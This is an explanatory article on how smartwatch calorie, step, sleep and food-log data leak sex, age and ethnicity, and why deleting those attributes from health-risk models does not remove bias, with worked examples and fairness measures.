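# How everyday health data reveals sex, age and ethnicity, and why deleting those attributes does not remove bias from a model

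## Protected attributes, proxies and attribute-blind models

Insurers, app makers and medical researchers estimate disease risk from records of everyday behaviour, such as steps, calories burned, meals and sleep. Suppose an insurer wants a model to score customers' health risk from one week of smartwatch data, and deletes the columns for sex, age and ethnicity before training to prevent discrimination. The model can still partly recover the deleted attributes, because the remaining columns differ between men and women, and between 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds. Two equally healthy customers may then get different scores because they belong to different groups.

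Insurers were interested in this kind of data well before smartwatches were common. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) discusses a 2010 newspaper report on life insurers experimenting with data about food purchases and exercise habits. The insurers planned to speed up applications from people who looked like good risks and send everyone else through the usual blood and urine tests. More recently, *Smart Rings Move Into Medicare Workflows* (Yesil, 2026) described Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US public health programme for older people, turning sleep data from consumer devices into clinical referrals.

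### What the data contains

In *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Erturk, Kamran and colleagues built a model at Apple on 27 measurements from the Apple Watch and iPhone, each averaged or totalled by the hour. One person's week is therefore a table of 168 hours by 27 measurements, or 4,536 cells. Many cells are empty because the watch takes some measurements only overnight or during a workout.

Eight of the variables describe activity, including steps, flights of stairs, active calories and basal calories (the energy a body burns at rest). Another eight describe gait and mobility, including walking speed, step length and the share of each stride in which both feet touch the ground. The rest cover heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen, wrist temperature, fitness, body mass and body mass index. Food logs come from a separate source, the entries that users type into calorie-counting apps.

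The Apple model compresses each week into an embedding, a list of numbers that later models can use in place of the original grid. Erturk and colleagues trained it on about 15 million weeks of data from 162,000 people and tested it on 57 health-related tasks. They want to detect states such as a past diagnosis of hypertension, a history of smoking and a current pregnancy.

Models can also predict health conditions from much less detailed data. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained a model called StepFM on step counts alone and used it to predict 21 conditions. Its AUROC for diabetes was 0.85, which means that given one random person with diabetes and one without, it scores the person with diabetes higher about 85 times in 100. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.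 StepFM's AUROC averaged 0.73 across all 21 conditions and was only 0.66 for depression.

Developers also do not need an elaborate model. *Beyond the Clinic* (2025) combined wearable data with medical records to predict ten health outcomes. Simple summaries of the wearable data gave better predictions than the embeddings of a general-purpose time-series model. A small company with a spreadsheet of daily averages can do this sort of work, so the questions below apply to far more organisations than Apple.

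### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age or ethnicity, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. People decide which characteristics to protect before any mathematical work begins. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) takes that decision as given in each problem, as does most technical work.

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that partly predicts a protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives height and zip code as examples, and adds that reasonable-looking features such as prior health care can also depend on protected attributes. In watch data, step length is a likely proxy for sex, because taller people take longer steps and men are taller than women on average.

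No single hour of heart rate data identifies a person's sex, but thousands of weakly predictive features can together predict it well. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the strength of proxies jointly. They train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from all the other features, and report its AUROC. On the insurer's table, a probe for sex with an AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than chance, while one with 0.9 would rank the two people correctly in 90 of 100 random pairs of one man and one woman.

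An attribute-blind model takes no protected attribute as input, either in training or in use. An ordinary model computes *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*, *A*), where *Ŷ* is the prediction, *A* is the protected attributes, and *X* is everything else the company knows about a person. An attribute-blind model computes *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*).

Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness", a name used mostly by its critics. In 2011, Dwork and colleagues called it "fairness through blindness" and listed it among the ideas that discrimination can easily get around. They thought a person's membership of a group could well be "embedded holographically" in the months or years of online activity that an advertiser might have on record. They argued that deleting the "sex" field from a Facebook profile would hide little if the rest of the profile was still there.

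The phrase "fairness through unawareness" was in use by October 2016, when Hardt, Price and Srebro put it in quotation marks in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They dismissed the approach in one sentence, because protected attributes can be predicted from other features. Kusner and colleagues then gave it the formal definition that later papers quote, under which an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use the protected attributes, *A*, in the decision. Any algorithm that uses only the other features, *X*, meets this definition, whatever information *X* contains.

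### Why builders and lawyers like deletion

Although that definition is weak, it is attractive because it requires so little. A builder can satisfy it by deleting the columns for sex, age and ethnicity, and an auditor can verify it by reading the list of inputs, without outcome data or a debate over what fairness means. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, mentions that deletion leaves a clear audit trail for regulators, and gives credit scoring under fair-lending rules as a typical use.

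There is also a legal reason to delete protected attributes. Many legal systems distinguish direct discrimination, where a decision-maker takes the attribute itself into account, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group more than others. Deleting the attribute offers a ready defence against a claim of direct discrimination. But the Alan Turing Institute points out that many jurisdictions also consider a model's effects on different groups, and deletion is no defence there. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) therefore overstates the case when it calls unawareness the only setting that could be considered coherent with the law.

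Deleting protected attributes also fits many people's sense of fairness. In a 2016 survey reported in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 American online workers which facts about a defendant a court could fairly use to predict reoffending. Only 21% thought it fair to use race, 26% gender and 44% age, against 95% for the number of prior offences. Support rose to 42% for race, 55% for gender and 61% for age when respondents were told that the feature would make the prediction more accurate. It fell below the original figures when they were told that the feature would make black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The survey was small and was about criminal justice. People may well feel differently about a heart-disease score, especially about using age in it.

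Builders of health models sometimes make a related argument from privacy. Wu and colleagues call step data "inherently privacy-preserving" compared with raw motion-sensor recordings, which is reasonable because those recordings capture much finer detail. But step counts may still reveal age. Diabetes and heart failure both become more common with age, so some of StepFM's accuracy on them may come from age-related patterns in the counts.

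### Leakage, use and harm

People discussing attribute-blind models often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the data contains the attribute, whether the model relies on it, and whether anyone is worse off. The answers can differ, as they do for step length.

Leakage is the presence, in data or in an embedding, of information that predicts a protected attribute. If a probe can predict sex from the step lengths in the insurer's table, the table leaks sex, whether or not the insurer ever builds a model.

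A model uses that leaked information when the information influences its output. The table leaks sex through step length, but a model that scores people only on how regularly they sleep does not use that leak. Suppose instead that the model treats short steps as a sign of frailty. Frail people do take shorter steps, but so do healthy short people, more of whom are women than men. The model's scores then depend partly on sex, even though sex is not one of its inputs.

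Whether a score harms people depends on how it is used. If the insurer charges more for a high score, healthy women pay more because of their height. If a wellness app uses the same score to offer free check-ups, healthy women get more check-ups than they need, and frail tall men may miss out. The model and the leakage are identical in both cases. Using a score can also be benign where a disease really is more common in one group. For example, a score that rises with age because heart disease does may send the right people to a doctor sooner.

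Deleting a protected attribute can create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example from car insurance, which has the same structure as the step-length case. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, for unrelated reasons, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour and leaves out race will overcharge members of that race. Adding race to a simple linear model fixes this, because the model can then separate the preference for red linked to aggression from the preference linked to race.

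Harm can also arise without leakage. Suppose resting heart rate has the same distribution in men and women but tracks disease more closely in men. A model that receives only heart rate cannot infer a person's sex, but it will still make more mistakes about women when predicting disease.

Label bias can also cause harm. It is a systematic difference between groups in how well the recorded outcome reflects what the model is meant to predict. If doctors miss a disease more often in one ethnic group, the records make that group look healthier than it is, and a model trained on them will tend to underestimate the group's risk. Proxies make this worse because they let the model learn that group's lower recorded rate. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced different flaws into seven datasets and found that label bias combined with proxies could do far more damage than having too few training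 examples from the disadvantaged group, a problem that had received more attention.

### Measuring differences between groups

AUROC is enough to measure leakage, but measuring harm requires comparing what happens to each group. Three measures that do this recur in the literature, and an invented example can illustrate all three. A wellness app has 100 male and 100 female users. It flags those at high risk of heart disease and offers each of them a free heart check. We know who later develops the disease.

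| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Develop heart disease | 20 | 10 |
| Flagged, among those who develop it | 16 | 8 |
| Stay healthy | 80 | 90 |
| Flagged, among those who stay healthy | 8 | 9 |
| Flagged in total | 24 | 17 |
| Share of flagged users who develop the disease | 67% | 47% |

The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of people given a favourable decision. Here the app offers a heart check to 24% of men and 17% of women, a gap of 7 percentage points. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the gap to be zero. Some legal tests use a ratio instead. Under the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention, one group's rate should be more than four-fifths of the other's. The women's rate here is about 71% of the men's, which is below that threshold.

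A gap of zero does not mean that the app works equally well for men and women. The app could close the gap by flagging the right men and picking women at random. A perfect model, which flagged exactly the people who go on to develop the disease, would fail the test here because it would flag 20 men and 10 women.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds partly to deal with those two problems. It requires a model to have the same error rates in each group. The model must flag the same share of each group among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who do not. The app meets this requirement because it flags 80% of the men and 80% of the women who develop heart disease (16 of 20 and 8 of 10), and 10% of both the healthy men and the healthy women (8 of 80 and 9 of 90). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only among people who have the outcome.

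Calibration within groups means that a risk score matches the actual rate of disease in each group. If a model gives people a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 men and 20 in every 100 women with that score should develop the disease. The app's flag fails the equivalent test, because a flagged man has a 67% chance of heart disease and a flagged woman 47%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a doctor who knows about such a failure has a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the patient's sex, which a common score was supposed to avoid.

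The app is therefore fair by one measure and unfair by two, and no improvement short of perfect prediction would make it fair by all three, because twice as many men as women develop the disease. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ like this, no imperfect score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups among sick people and among healthy people. Their theorem also covers scores computed without access to group membership, so deleting the attribute does not remove the conflict.

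The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that the scores were calibrated, which was also true. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute back to educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They extend earlier results by showing that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in both groups, equal error rates at every threshold, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. Most diseases that an insurer would want to predict from watch data are more common at some ages than others, and many are more common in one sex, so base rates usually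 differ for health scores.

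## How calorie, step and sleep figures come to carry sex, age and ethnicity

After the insurer deletes sex, age and ethnicity from its smartwatch table, the remaining data still contains information about them for three reasons. First, the manufacturer calculates some of the figures, especially calories, using the sex and age that users enter in their profiles. Second, people in different groups walk and sleep differently on average. Third, groups differ in how they come to own a device and in which days and hours are missing from their records.

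### Calories calculated from a profile

A watch cannot measure the energy a body burns at rest, which laboratories measure by analysing the gases a person breathes in and out. Manufacturers instead estimate it with an equation, then add an allowance for the movement and heart rate the watch detects. Google's *How does my Fitbit device calculate my daily activity?* lists height, weight, sex and age as the inputs to the resting estimate, and puts resting energy at half or more of the calories a person burns in a day.

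One widely used equation comes from Mifflin, St Jeor and colleagues (1990), in *A new predictive equation for resting energy expenditure in healthy individuals*. They measured resting energy in 247 women and 251 men aged 19 to 78 and fitted a regression to the results. The usual version rounds their coefficients, as in the calculator at MSD Manuals' *Mifflin-St. Jeor Resting Energy Expenditure (REE)*:

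*REE* = 10 × weight + 6.25 × height − 5 × age + *s*

*REE* is daily resting energy expenditure in kilocalories (kcal), which are listed as calories on food labels. Weight is in kilograms, height in centimetres and age in years. The last term, *s*, is +5 for a man and −161 for a woman.

For a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall, the first three terms come to 700 + 1,062.5 − 200 = 1,562.5. The equation then gives 1,567.5 kcal for a man and 1,401.5 kcal for a woman, a gap of 166 kcal. The gap is the same for every combination of weight, height and age, because sex enters the equation only through *s*.

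Anyone who has the other quantities can run the equation backwards:

*s* = *REE* − 10 × weight − 6.25 × height + 5 × age

An answer near +5 means the profile listed the user as male, and one near −161 means female. If the insurer deletes age but keeps sex, the same rearrangement gives age. An error of 1 kcal then shifts the estimated age by only a fifth of a year, although a weight that is out of date by 1 kg shifts it by two years.

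The insurer in our example has deleted sex and age. Its table may still contain weight and height, because the Apple data that Erturk and colleagues used includes body mass and body mass index, and dividing body mass by body mass index gives the square of height in metres. Subtracting the weight and height terms from *REE* leaves *s* − 5 × age, a single number that depends on both sex and age. The 166 kcal difference between the sexes equals the effect of 166 / 5 = 33.2 years of age, so a woman has the same remainder as a man 33.2 years older. For the 40-year-old woman the remainder is −361, which also fits a 73-year-old man.

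A second signal that changes with age can separate the two candidates. For example, peak heart rate during exercise is usually much lower at 73 than at 40. Often the remainder is enough by itself. For the 40-year-old man it is −195, and the only female who matches it is a girl aged 6.8. If all customers are between 18 and 90, the remainder is enough to determine the sex and age of every man under 51 and every woman over 57. Only younger women and older men remain ambiguous.

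If the table has resting calories but neither weight nor height, the equation cannot be inverted to recover sex, because the 166 kcal it adds for men could also come from an extra 16.6 kg of weight. The column is still a good proxy for sex, since men are on average taller and heavier, and both differences also raise the figure. For a man who is 13 cm taller and 10 kg heavier than a woman of the same age, the figure is 347 kcal higher. Ethnicity is not in the equation, so the calculation adds nothing about it beyond what height and weight already reveal.

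True resting energy would be a much weaker clue to sex than the calculated figure, because it includes individual variation that the equation leaves out. The regression that Mifflin and colleagues fitted explained 71% of the variation in measured resting energy. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics cites one study in which the equation came within 10% of the measured value for 82% of non-obese adults. Ten per cent of 1,567.5 kcal is 157 kcal, nearly the whole sex term, so individual variation would often hide a person's sex.

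The sex term in the calorie equation is mostly a proxy for lean muscle mass, which the watch does not measure. Capodilupo, in *Calorie Tracking Explained*, a page for the wristband maker WHOOP, notes that men and women of the same size with the same lean muscle mass tend to burn very similar amounts at rest. Because the equation includes sex, a health model can use the resulting calorie figure as a proxy for sex.

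### What manufacturers publish

Manufacturers generally disclose the inputs to their calculations but not the exact equations. Apple (2024) calculates resting energy from weight, height, age, sex and wheelchair status, varies it slightly with current activity, and gives a flow diagram instead of a formula. Polar (2018) adjusts a published equation by Schofield according to its own research and calls the resulting algorithms proprietary. WHOOP calculates resting energy from the user's profile and also treats its formula for active calories as proprietary.

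Fitbit, which Google owns, is a partial exception. A developer posting as Gondwana (2024) on Fitbit's forum asked about equations in the company's documentation for outside programmers. A Google engineer replied that they match published formulas for a person's total daily energy needs, which are separate for men and women:

Men: 864 − 9.72 × age + *PA* × (14.2 × weight + 503 × height)

Women: 387 − 7.31 × age + *PA* × (10.9 × weight + 660.7 × height)

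Height is in metres, and *PA* is a factor that rises from 1.0 for a sedentary person to about 1.5 for a very active one. The engineer described that part of the documentation as very old and did not confirm which factor Fitbit applies. Gondwana worked backwards from personal data and got a factor of about 1.2.

With a factor of 1.0, the 40-year-old from the earlier example gets 2,324 kcal as a man and 1,981 as a woman, a gap of 343 kcal, which is twice as large as before. Unlike the Mifflin–St Jeor equation, these formulas also reveal sex through weight change. If a customer loses 5 kg, the figure falls by 71 kcal for a man and by 54.5 for a woman. Dividing the change in calories by the change in weight therefore reveals the customer's sex without their age or height, if the activity factor is known and stays fixed.

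Keeping the equation secret does little to protect users. A formula of the Mifflin–St Jeor type has five unknown coefficients, so someone who knows the sex, age, weight and height of five sufficiently different users can solve for all of them. A machine-learning model can skip this step and learn from outcomes alone that a certain combination of calories and weight goes with more heart disease, even if no one on the team notices that the combination is a proxy for being male.

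### Columns that survive deletion

Resting energy, or basal metabolic rate, often reaches developers as a separate column. Fitbit's *User-profile API*, a programming interface for apps on the device, lists it in the same profile as age and gender. Google's *Calories and energy data types* describes a newer interface that supplies it as a series of daily rates, updated when, for example, the user's weight changes. A developer who deletes "age" and "gender" but keeps "basal metabolic rate" still has a number that the manufacturer computed from both.

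Deleting the resting-calorie column is not enough either if total and active calories remain, because the difference between them is resting calories. Days when nobody wore the device reveal even more. Fitbit's *Get Activity Intraday by Date Range* says the service gives every minute of such a day the same value, which is the estimated daily energy divided by 1,440. Under the Mifflin–St Jeor equation, that value would be 1.09 kcal for the man in the example and 0.97 kcal for the woman. *Fitbit Routine BMR Calorie Data*, from the data-integration firm Validic, gives an example record with zero steps and 760 kcal, all of it resting energy. A data-cleaning rule that drops days without any calories would keep these days.

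Distance can leak sex in the same way. Google calculates it by multiplying steps by stride length, which it sets from the user's height and sex, so dividing distance by steps recovers the stride length. The leak weakens once a user tracks a run by GPS, because Fitbit then replaces the assumed stride length with a measured one. The measured stride length still depends on height, so it carries some information about sex.

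All these figures depend on what the user typed in. If someone entered the wrong sex or never updated an old weight, their calorie figures are calculated from that entry, so the inversion recovers the details in the profile, which may not be true of the person.

### Differences in steps, walking and sleep

Step counts and sleep records do not usually depend on a user's profile, but their averages still differ between groups. The largest set of figures comes from All of Us, a US government programme that collects health data from volunteers. *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) summarises Fitbit records from more than 59,000 volunteers. Men took a median of 7,264 steps a day and women 6,114. Women slept slightly longer, 6.8 hours against 6.6 for men.

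The gap between boys and girls is wider. *Social epidemiology of Fitbit daily steps in early adolescence* (Nagata, Alsamman and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of Fitbit data from 6,460 children aged 10 to 14 in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. After adjusting for age, ethnicity, household income and other factors, it found that boys took 1,544 more steps a day than girls. Each additional year of age was associated with 282 fewer daily steps.

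*Daily-Life Walking Speed, Quality and Quantity Derived from a Wrist Motion Sensor* (Chan, Lord and Brodie, 2024) compared groups among 73,438 people aged 45 to 79 in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using one week of data per person. Women took more steps than men, 7,980 a day against 7,473, but men walked faster, with a top everyday speed averaging 1.54 metres a second against 1.46 for women.

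Such gaps are easier to compare when divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. The result is usually written *d*. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, its AUROC for predicting group membership is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The table applies this formula to the published figures. The All of Us rows are rougher than the others because their standard deviations are estimates based on the range of the middle half of participants, and the published sleep figures are rounded to a tenth of an hour.

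| Feature and groups | Averages | Gap (*d*) | AUROC alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps, men and women | 7,264 and 6,114 | 0.3 | 0.59 | Patten and colleagues |
| Daily steps, boys and girls | 1,544 apart | 0.5 | 0.63 | Nagata and colleagues |
| Daily steps, men and women | 7,473 and 7,980 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Chan and colleagues |
| Top walking speed, men and women | 1.54 and 1.46 m/s | 1.2 | 0.79 | Chan and colleagues |
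| Daily steps, ages 45–54 and 75–79 | 8,200 and 6,413 | 0.7 | 0.68 | Chan and colleagues |
| Nightly sleep, White and Black adults | 6.8 and 6.2 hours | 0.8 | 0.71 | Patten and colleagues |
| Daily steps, White and Black adults | 6,434 and 5,933 | 0.2 | 0.54 | Patten and colleagues |

Most of these features are weak clues. Walking speed is the strongest, but part of the gap between men and women may come from how speed was estimated. Chan and colleagues estimated the speed of UK Biobank participants from wrist movements, rather than timing them over a measured distance, and used a regression whose inputs include the person's sex and height. Their speed column is therefore partly a calculated figure, like calories, and a developer who uses it may be putting back the attribute the insurer deleted.

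A model could pick out many of the oldest customers from step counts alone, but could hardly tell a 30-year-old from a 60-year-old. In All of Us, the median step count barely changes between the 25–34 age group (6,732) and the 55–64 group (6,608). It then falls to 5,098 at 75–84 and 3,460 at 85 and over.

Which sex takes more steps also varies between populations. Among older English adults in *Social, economic, and environmental disparities in device-measured 24-hour movement behaviors*, women took 465 fewer steps a day than men. Among 805 US college students in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Physical Activity and Wellness Behaviors in College Students*, women took about 400 more.

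A sex difference in step counts can also appear within one population when circumstances change. *Do leaders walk the extra mile?* followed university staff and students before and during a team step challenge. Beforehand, women and men averaged almost the same number of steps, 8,967 and 8,973. During the challenge, the averages rose to 10,257 for women and 11,402 for men. An insurer that rewards customers for walking could similarly make its step data more informative about sex.

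In All of Us, sleep is a better clue to ethnicity than steps are. Median sleep was 6.8 hours for White participants, 6.6 for Hispanic or Latino, 6.4 for Asian and 6.2 for Black participants. Patten and colleagues urge researchers to consider social factors such as neighbourhood and stress before interpreting such differences. But if short sleep goes with being Black in a model's training data, the sleep column is a proxy for ethnicity, whatever the cause.

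The step gap between Black and White participants is less stable, because it depends on how they got their Fitbit. Some already owned one when they joined All of Us, and others received one free from the programme. Black participants took about 550 fewer steps a day than White participants among those who already owned a Fitbit, but 125 more among those who received a free one.

Nagata and colleagues found that Black children took 329 more steps a day than White children overall. In higher-income households they took about 520 fewer, though that estimate was not quite statistically significant. Asian girls took about 670 more steps a day than White girls, while Asian boys took no more than White boys. Steps alone would therefore be a poor guide to ethnicity among these children, but steps combined with income or sex would be a somewhat better one.

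Step counts may also reveal ethnicity through where people live, which is a well-known proxy for it. Jeong, Roghanizad and colleagues (2025), in *Data from the All of Us research program*, found that daily steps vary with geography and the built environment.

### Food logs

The cohort studies above measured movement and sleep, so the claim that food logs reveal sex is an inference from energy needs. People whose weight is stable eat roughly as much as they burn. By the formulas the Google engineer quoted, a sedentary man of 40 who weighs 70 kg and is 170 cm tall needs 343 kcal a day more than a sedentary woman of the same age and size, and most men are also bigger than most women. Total calories alone should therefore reveal sex to some degree if food logs are honest and complete.

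Real food logs contain large errors. Capodilupo points out that US rules let the calorie count on a food label be wrong by up to 20%, and that restaurant menus tend to understate calories. An error of 20% on a 2,000 kcal day is 400 kcal, more than the gap between the two 40-year-olds. These errors affect everyone who eats the same food and make the difference between the sexes harder to detect, although averaging over many different meals reduces them somewhat.

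People also forget snacks and underestimate portions. If men and women left out the same fraction of their calories, the logged gap between them would shrink slightly, by that fraction. The logged gap would be wider than the real one if women left out more than men, and narrower if men left out more. A calorie-counting app could add another difference if it sets daily targets with an equation like Mifflin–St Jeor, because users who eat or log towards their target would copy the equation's sex difference into their food records.

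The names and times of meals might reveal a lot about ethnicity, but total calories probably won't. Certain regional dishes logged every week are a plausible clue to a family's origins. A month without daytime entries that coincides with Ramadan suggests a Muslim user. A developer who reduces the log to daily calories, protein and fat removes these clues but keeps those about sex.

### Who wears a device, and what is missing

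A customer's data can also reveal group membership through how it was recorded. Of the All of Us participants who brought their own Fitbit, 77% were White, 5.5% were Black and 18% were 65 or older. Of those who received a free one, 55% were White, 9.7% were Black and 34% were 65 or older. If an insurer gave devices to some customers and let others connect their own, a column recording who was given a device would carry information about ethnicity and age. The device model might too, since All of Us offered its free-device participants only two product lines, while the full dataset contains 41 models.

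The way people log data reveals less about their sex. *The Association Between Logging Steps Using a Website, App, or Fitbit* covered 30,040 people who joined a walking programme in 2018. Women made up 65% of those who logged only through the app, 75% of those who used only a Fitbit and 74% of those who never logged anything. Knowing the method slightly changes the odds that a person is a woman, but most people in every category were women.

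Gaps in a person's record can also carry information. Patten and colleagues warn that missing wearable data is unlikely to be random, because mood, health and other characteristics can affect when people take their devices off. Gaps are common in the All of Us data, where participants contributed a median of 159 valid nights of sleep over a median period of 464 days.

A developer has to fill the empty cells with something, such as a zero, an average or a marker for "missing". A model can learn from the pattern of missing data unless the developer hides it. For example, if older users more often charge their watches overnight, a run of identical average values from midnight to seven is a sign that the user is older.

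The sleep analysis in All of Us gives an idea of how large such effects are. It included only participants who had slept at least four hours on at least 70% of the days they contributed. The number of White participants who qualified was 64% of the number in the step analysis, compared with 55% for Black participants. A column recording only whether someone met this rule would distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.55. The rule does not separate missing nights from nights of very short sleep, so the difference is not purely due to recording.

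UK Biobank is a counterexample. When Chan and colleagues compared the people they included with those they excluded, the differences in age, sex and ethnicity were all below one percentage point. Those volunteers wore a research device for one week at scientists' request. People who wear their own watch for years have more opportunity to develop different habits, so the insurer's data is probably more like the All of Us data than UK Biobank's.

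Some gaps in the data come from the sensor. A watch measures heart rate by shining light into the skin, and melanin absorbs much of that light, especially the green light that Apple uses during workouts. The Apple Watch adjusts its sensor's brightness and sensitivity to compensate, and gives no reading when the signal is too poor. Patten and colleagues cite research suggesting that Fitbits measure heart rate less reliably in people with darker skin. Where the compensation falls short, people with darker skin will have more missing or erratic heart-rate values, and that pattern becomes a proxy for ethnicity. Tattoos and cold weather also interrupt readings, which makes the proxy less precise.

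Step counts have a similar problem. Google tells Fitbit users that the device needs a swinging arm to count steps, so it misses some steps when people walk with both hands on a pram or a walking frame. People who use prams or walking frames are not a random sample of the population.

### How weak signals add up

A simple calculation gives the combined strength of many weak clues like these.

Suppose a table has *k* features. Within each group every feature follows a normal curve and is independent of the rest, and each differs between men and women by *d* standard deviations. Reverse the sign of any feature on which women score higher, and add them all up. The gap between the groups on the total is *k* times the gap on one feature. The spread within each group grows only by a factor of √*k*, because a person's high values on some features partly cancel low values on others. The groups therefore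 differ on the total by *d*√*k* standard deviations. Putting this into the earlier formula for a single feature gives:

AUROC = Φ(*d* × √(*k* / 2))

With *d* = 0.3, about the size of the sex gap in steps in All of Us, one feature gives an AUROC of 0.58, ten give 0.75, and 27, the number of measurements in the Apple data, give 0.86. Reaching 0.95 would take about 60 such features.

Real features differ in strength, so the formula uses the sum of their squared gaps in place of *k* times *d*², and strong features dominate that sum. In UK Biobank, the sex gaps in steps, sleep and the share of walking done with a swinging arm are each between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. If these three features were independent, together they would give an AUROC of about 0.60. Walking speed alone gives 0.79, about the same as 15 independent features that each have a gap of 0.3. An insurer trying to reduce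 leakage could therefore start by looking for a few strong columns, particularly calculated ones.

Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. People who take many steps also tend to burn more active calories and climb more stairs, so the calorie and stair columns partly repeat the step column. If every pair of features has a correlation of *ρ* within each group, and all the gaps point in the direction of that shared variation, then *k* features separate the groups only as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The table shows the effect for *d* = 0.3.

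| Correlation between features | 1 feature | 10 features | 27 features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between such features limits the AUROC to 0.75, however many are combined. The 4,536 cells in one person's week are also correlated. Steps at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, for example, are a good predictor of steps at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, so the week contains far fewer independent pieces of information than cells. If the cells were independent, a gap between groups of just 0.05 standard deviations in each would produce an AUROC of 0.99.

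Correlation between features can also make a group easier to identify. Suppose men and women differ by 0.3 standard deviations on one feature and not at all on a second, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 within each sex. The first feature alone identifies sex with an AUROC of 0.58, and the second alone is no better than chance, at 0.5, but together they reach 0.69. The second feature accounts for most of the variation in the first that is unrelated to sex, so subtracting it makes the difference between men and women easier to detect. Weight has the same effect in the calorie equation. Resting calories vary widely because people's weights do, and once a model has adjusted for weight and height, the remaining differences depend only on sex and age.

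The general formula accounts for both effects by replacing *d*√*k* with the Mahalanobis distance, √(*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*), where *δ* is the list of gaps and *Σ* is the table of correlations between features within each group. An analyst who has estimated the gaps and correlations from real data can then calculate the highest AUROC any model could achieve from the features, assuming they are normally distributed and have the same correlations in both groups.

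A trained classifier may do worse than that if it has few examples to learn from, or better if the groups differ in ways that averages miss, such as how much their bedtimes vary. It also needs to be used on people similar to those in its training data. A classifier trained on All of Us would treat a high step count as a sign that someone is male, but in UK Biobank a high step count suggests that someone is female.

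## How accurately sex, age and ethnicity have been recovered

Researchers have tried to recover sex and age from step counts, watch summaries and raw recordings of people walking, with results ranging from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. More detailed data explains part of that range, and so does easier testing, since some studies tested their models on people who were also in the training data. Direct tests of whether everyday wearable data reveals ethnicity are much harder to find.

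### A week of step counts

Surma, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *You Are How You Walk*, asked what an outsider could learn from one week of step counts alone. For seven days, 997 adults aged 30 to 91 in a German city wore a thigh sensor. The sensor counted steps in each 15-second interval, giving 40,320 counts per person. The researchers tried to predict each person's sex (which they call gender), whether the person was under 55, and whether their level of education was medium or high.

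Raw step counts are hard for most classifiers to use, because starting a morning walk five minutes late produces a very different list of numbers. Surma and colleagues therefore summarised the counts in several ways. One method divided the week into windows and calculated simple statistics for each, such as the total, the median or the highest 15-second count. Another counted how many intervals in each window contained no steps, one or two steps, three or four steps, and so on. They also tried compressing the counts with a neural network, but this usually made the predictions worse.

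Age was the easiest attribute to recover. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.78 using only the highest 15-second count in each hour, which reflects walking speed, and older people tend to walk more slowly.

Sex was harder to predict until the researchers split the week into bouts of walking, each ending when the wearer took no steps for two minutes. They scored every bout separately, discarded the least certain half of the scores, and combined the rest into one prediction per person. In the first round of tests, the best AUROC for sex was 0.67 with fixed windows and 0.87 with bouts. For age, the best AUROC was lower with bouts (0.69) than with fixed windows (0.78).

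Some of that 0.87 was luck. Surma and colleagues produced 149,433 results, about 50,000 for each attribute, and in the first round they tested each model on a single random fifth of the participants, or about 200 people. At that size, a model that only guesses will score above 0.54 about one time in six. The best of 50,000 independent guessing models would probably reach about 0.67, which is as high as the best fixed-window score for sex. The real models shared data and features, so their scores were far from independent and chance would have raised the top score less, but the highest of so many scores is still bound to overstate how well the model works.

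To correct for this, the researchers retested their best models with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the participants into five groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the other four. The best AUROC for sex fell to 0.78, and the best for age stayed at 0.78. Both are probably still slightly too high, because the researchers had chosen these models using data from the same 997 people. A much larger training set could raise accuracy, since 800 people is very few for a neural network.

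A model with an AUROC of 0.78 can correctly classify the sex of only about 71% of people, if men's and women's scores follow normal curves with the same spread and the two groups are the same size.

The model trained to predict education had an AUROC of 0.65, and most of that seems to come from age. Younger participants tended to have more education, and when Surma and colleagues used the output of a model trained to predict age to rank participants by education, the AUROC was 0.64. A classifier can therefore appear to detect one attribute when it is detecting another that is correlated with it in that sample.

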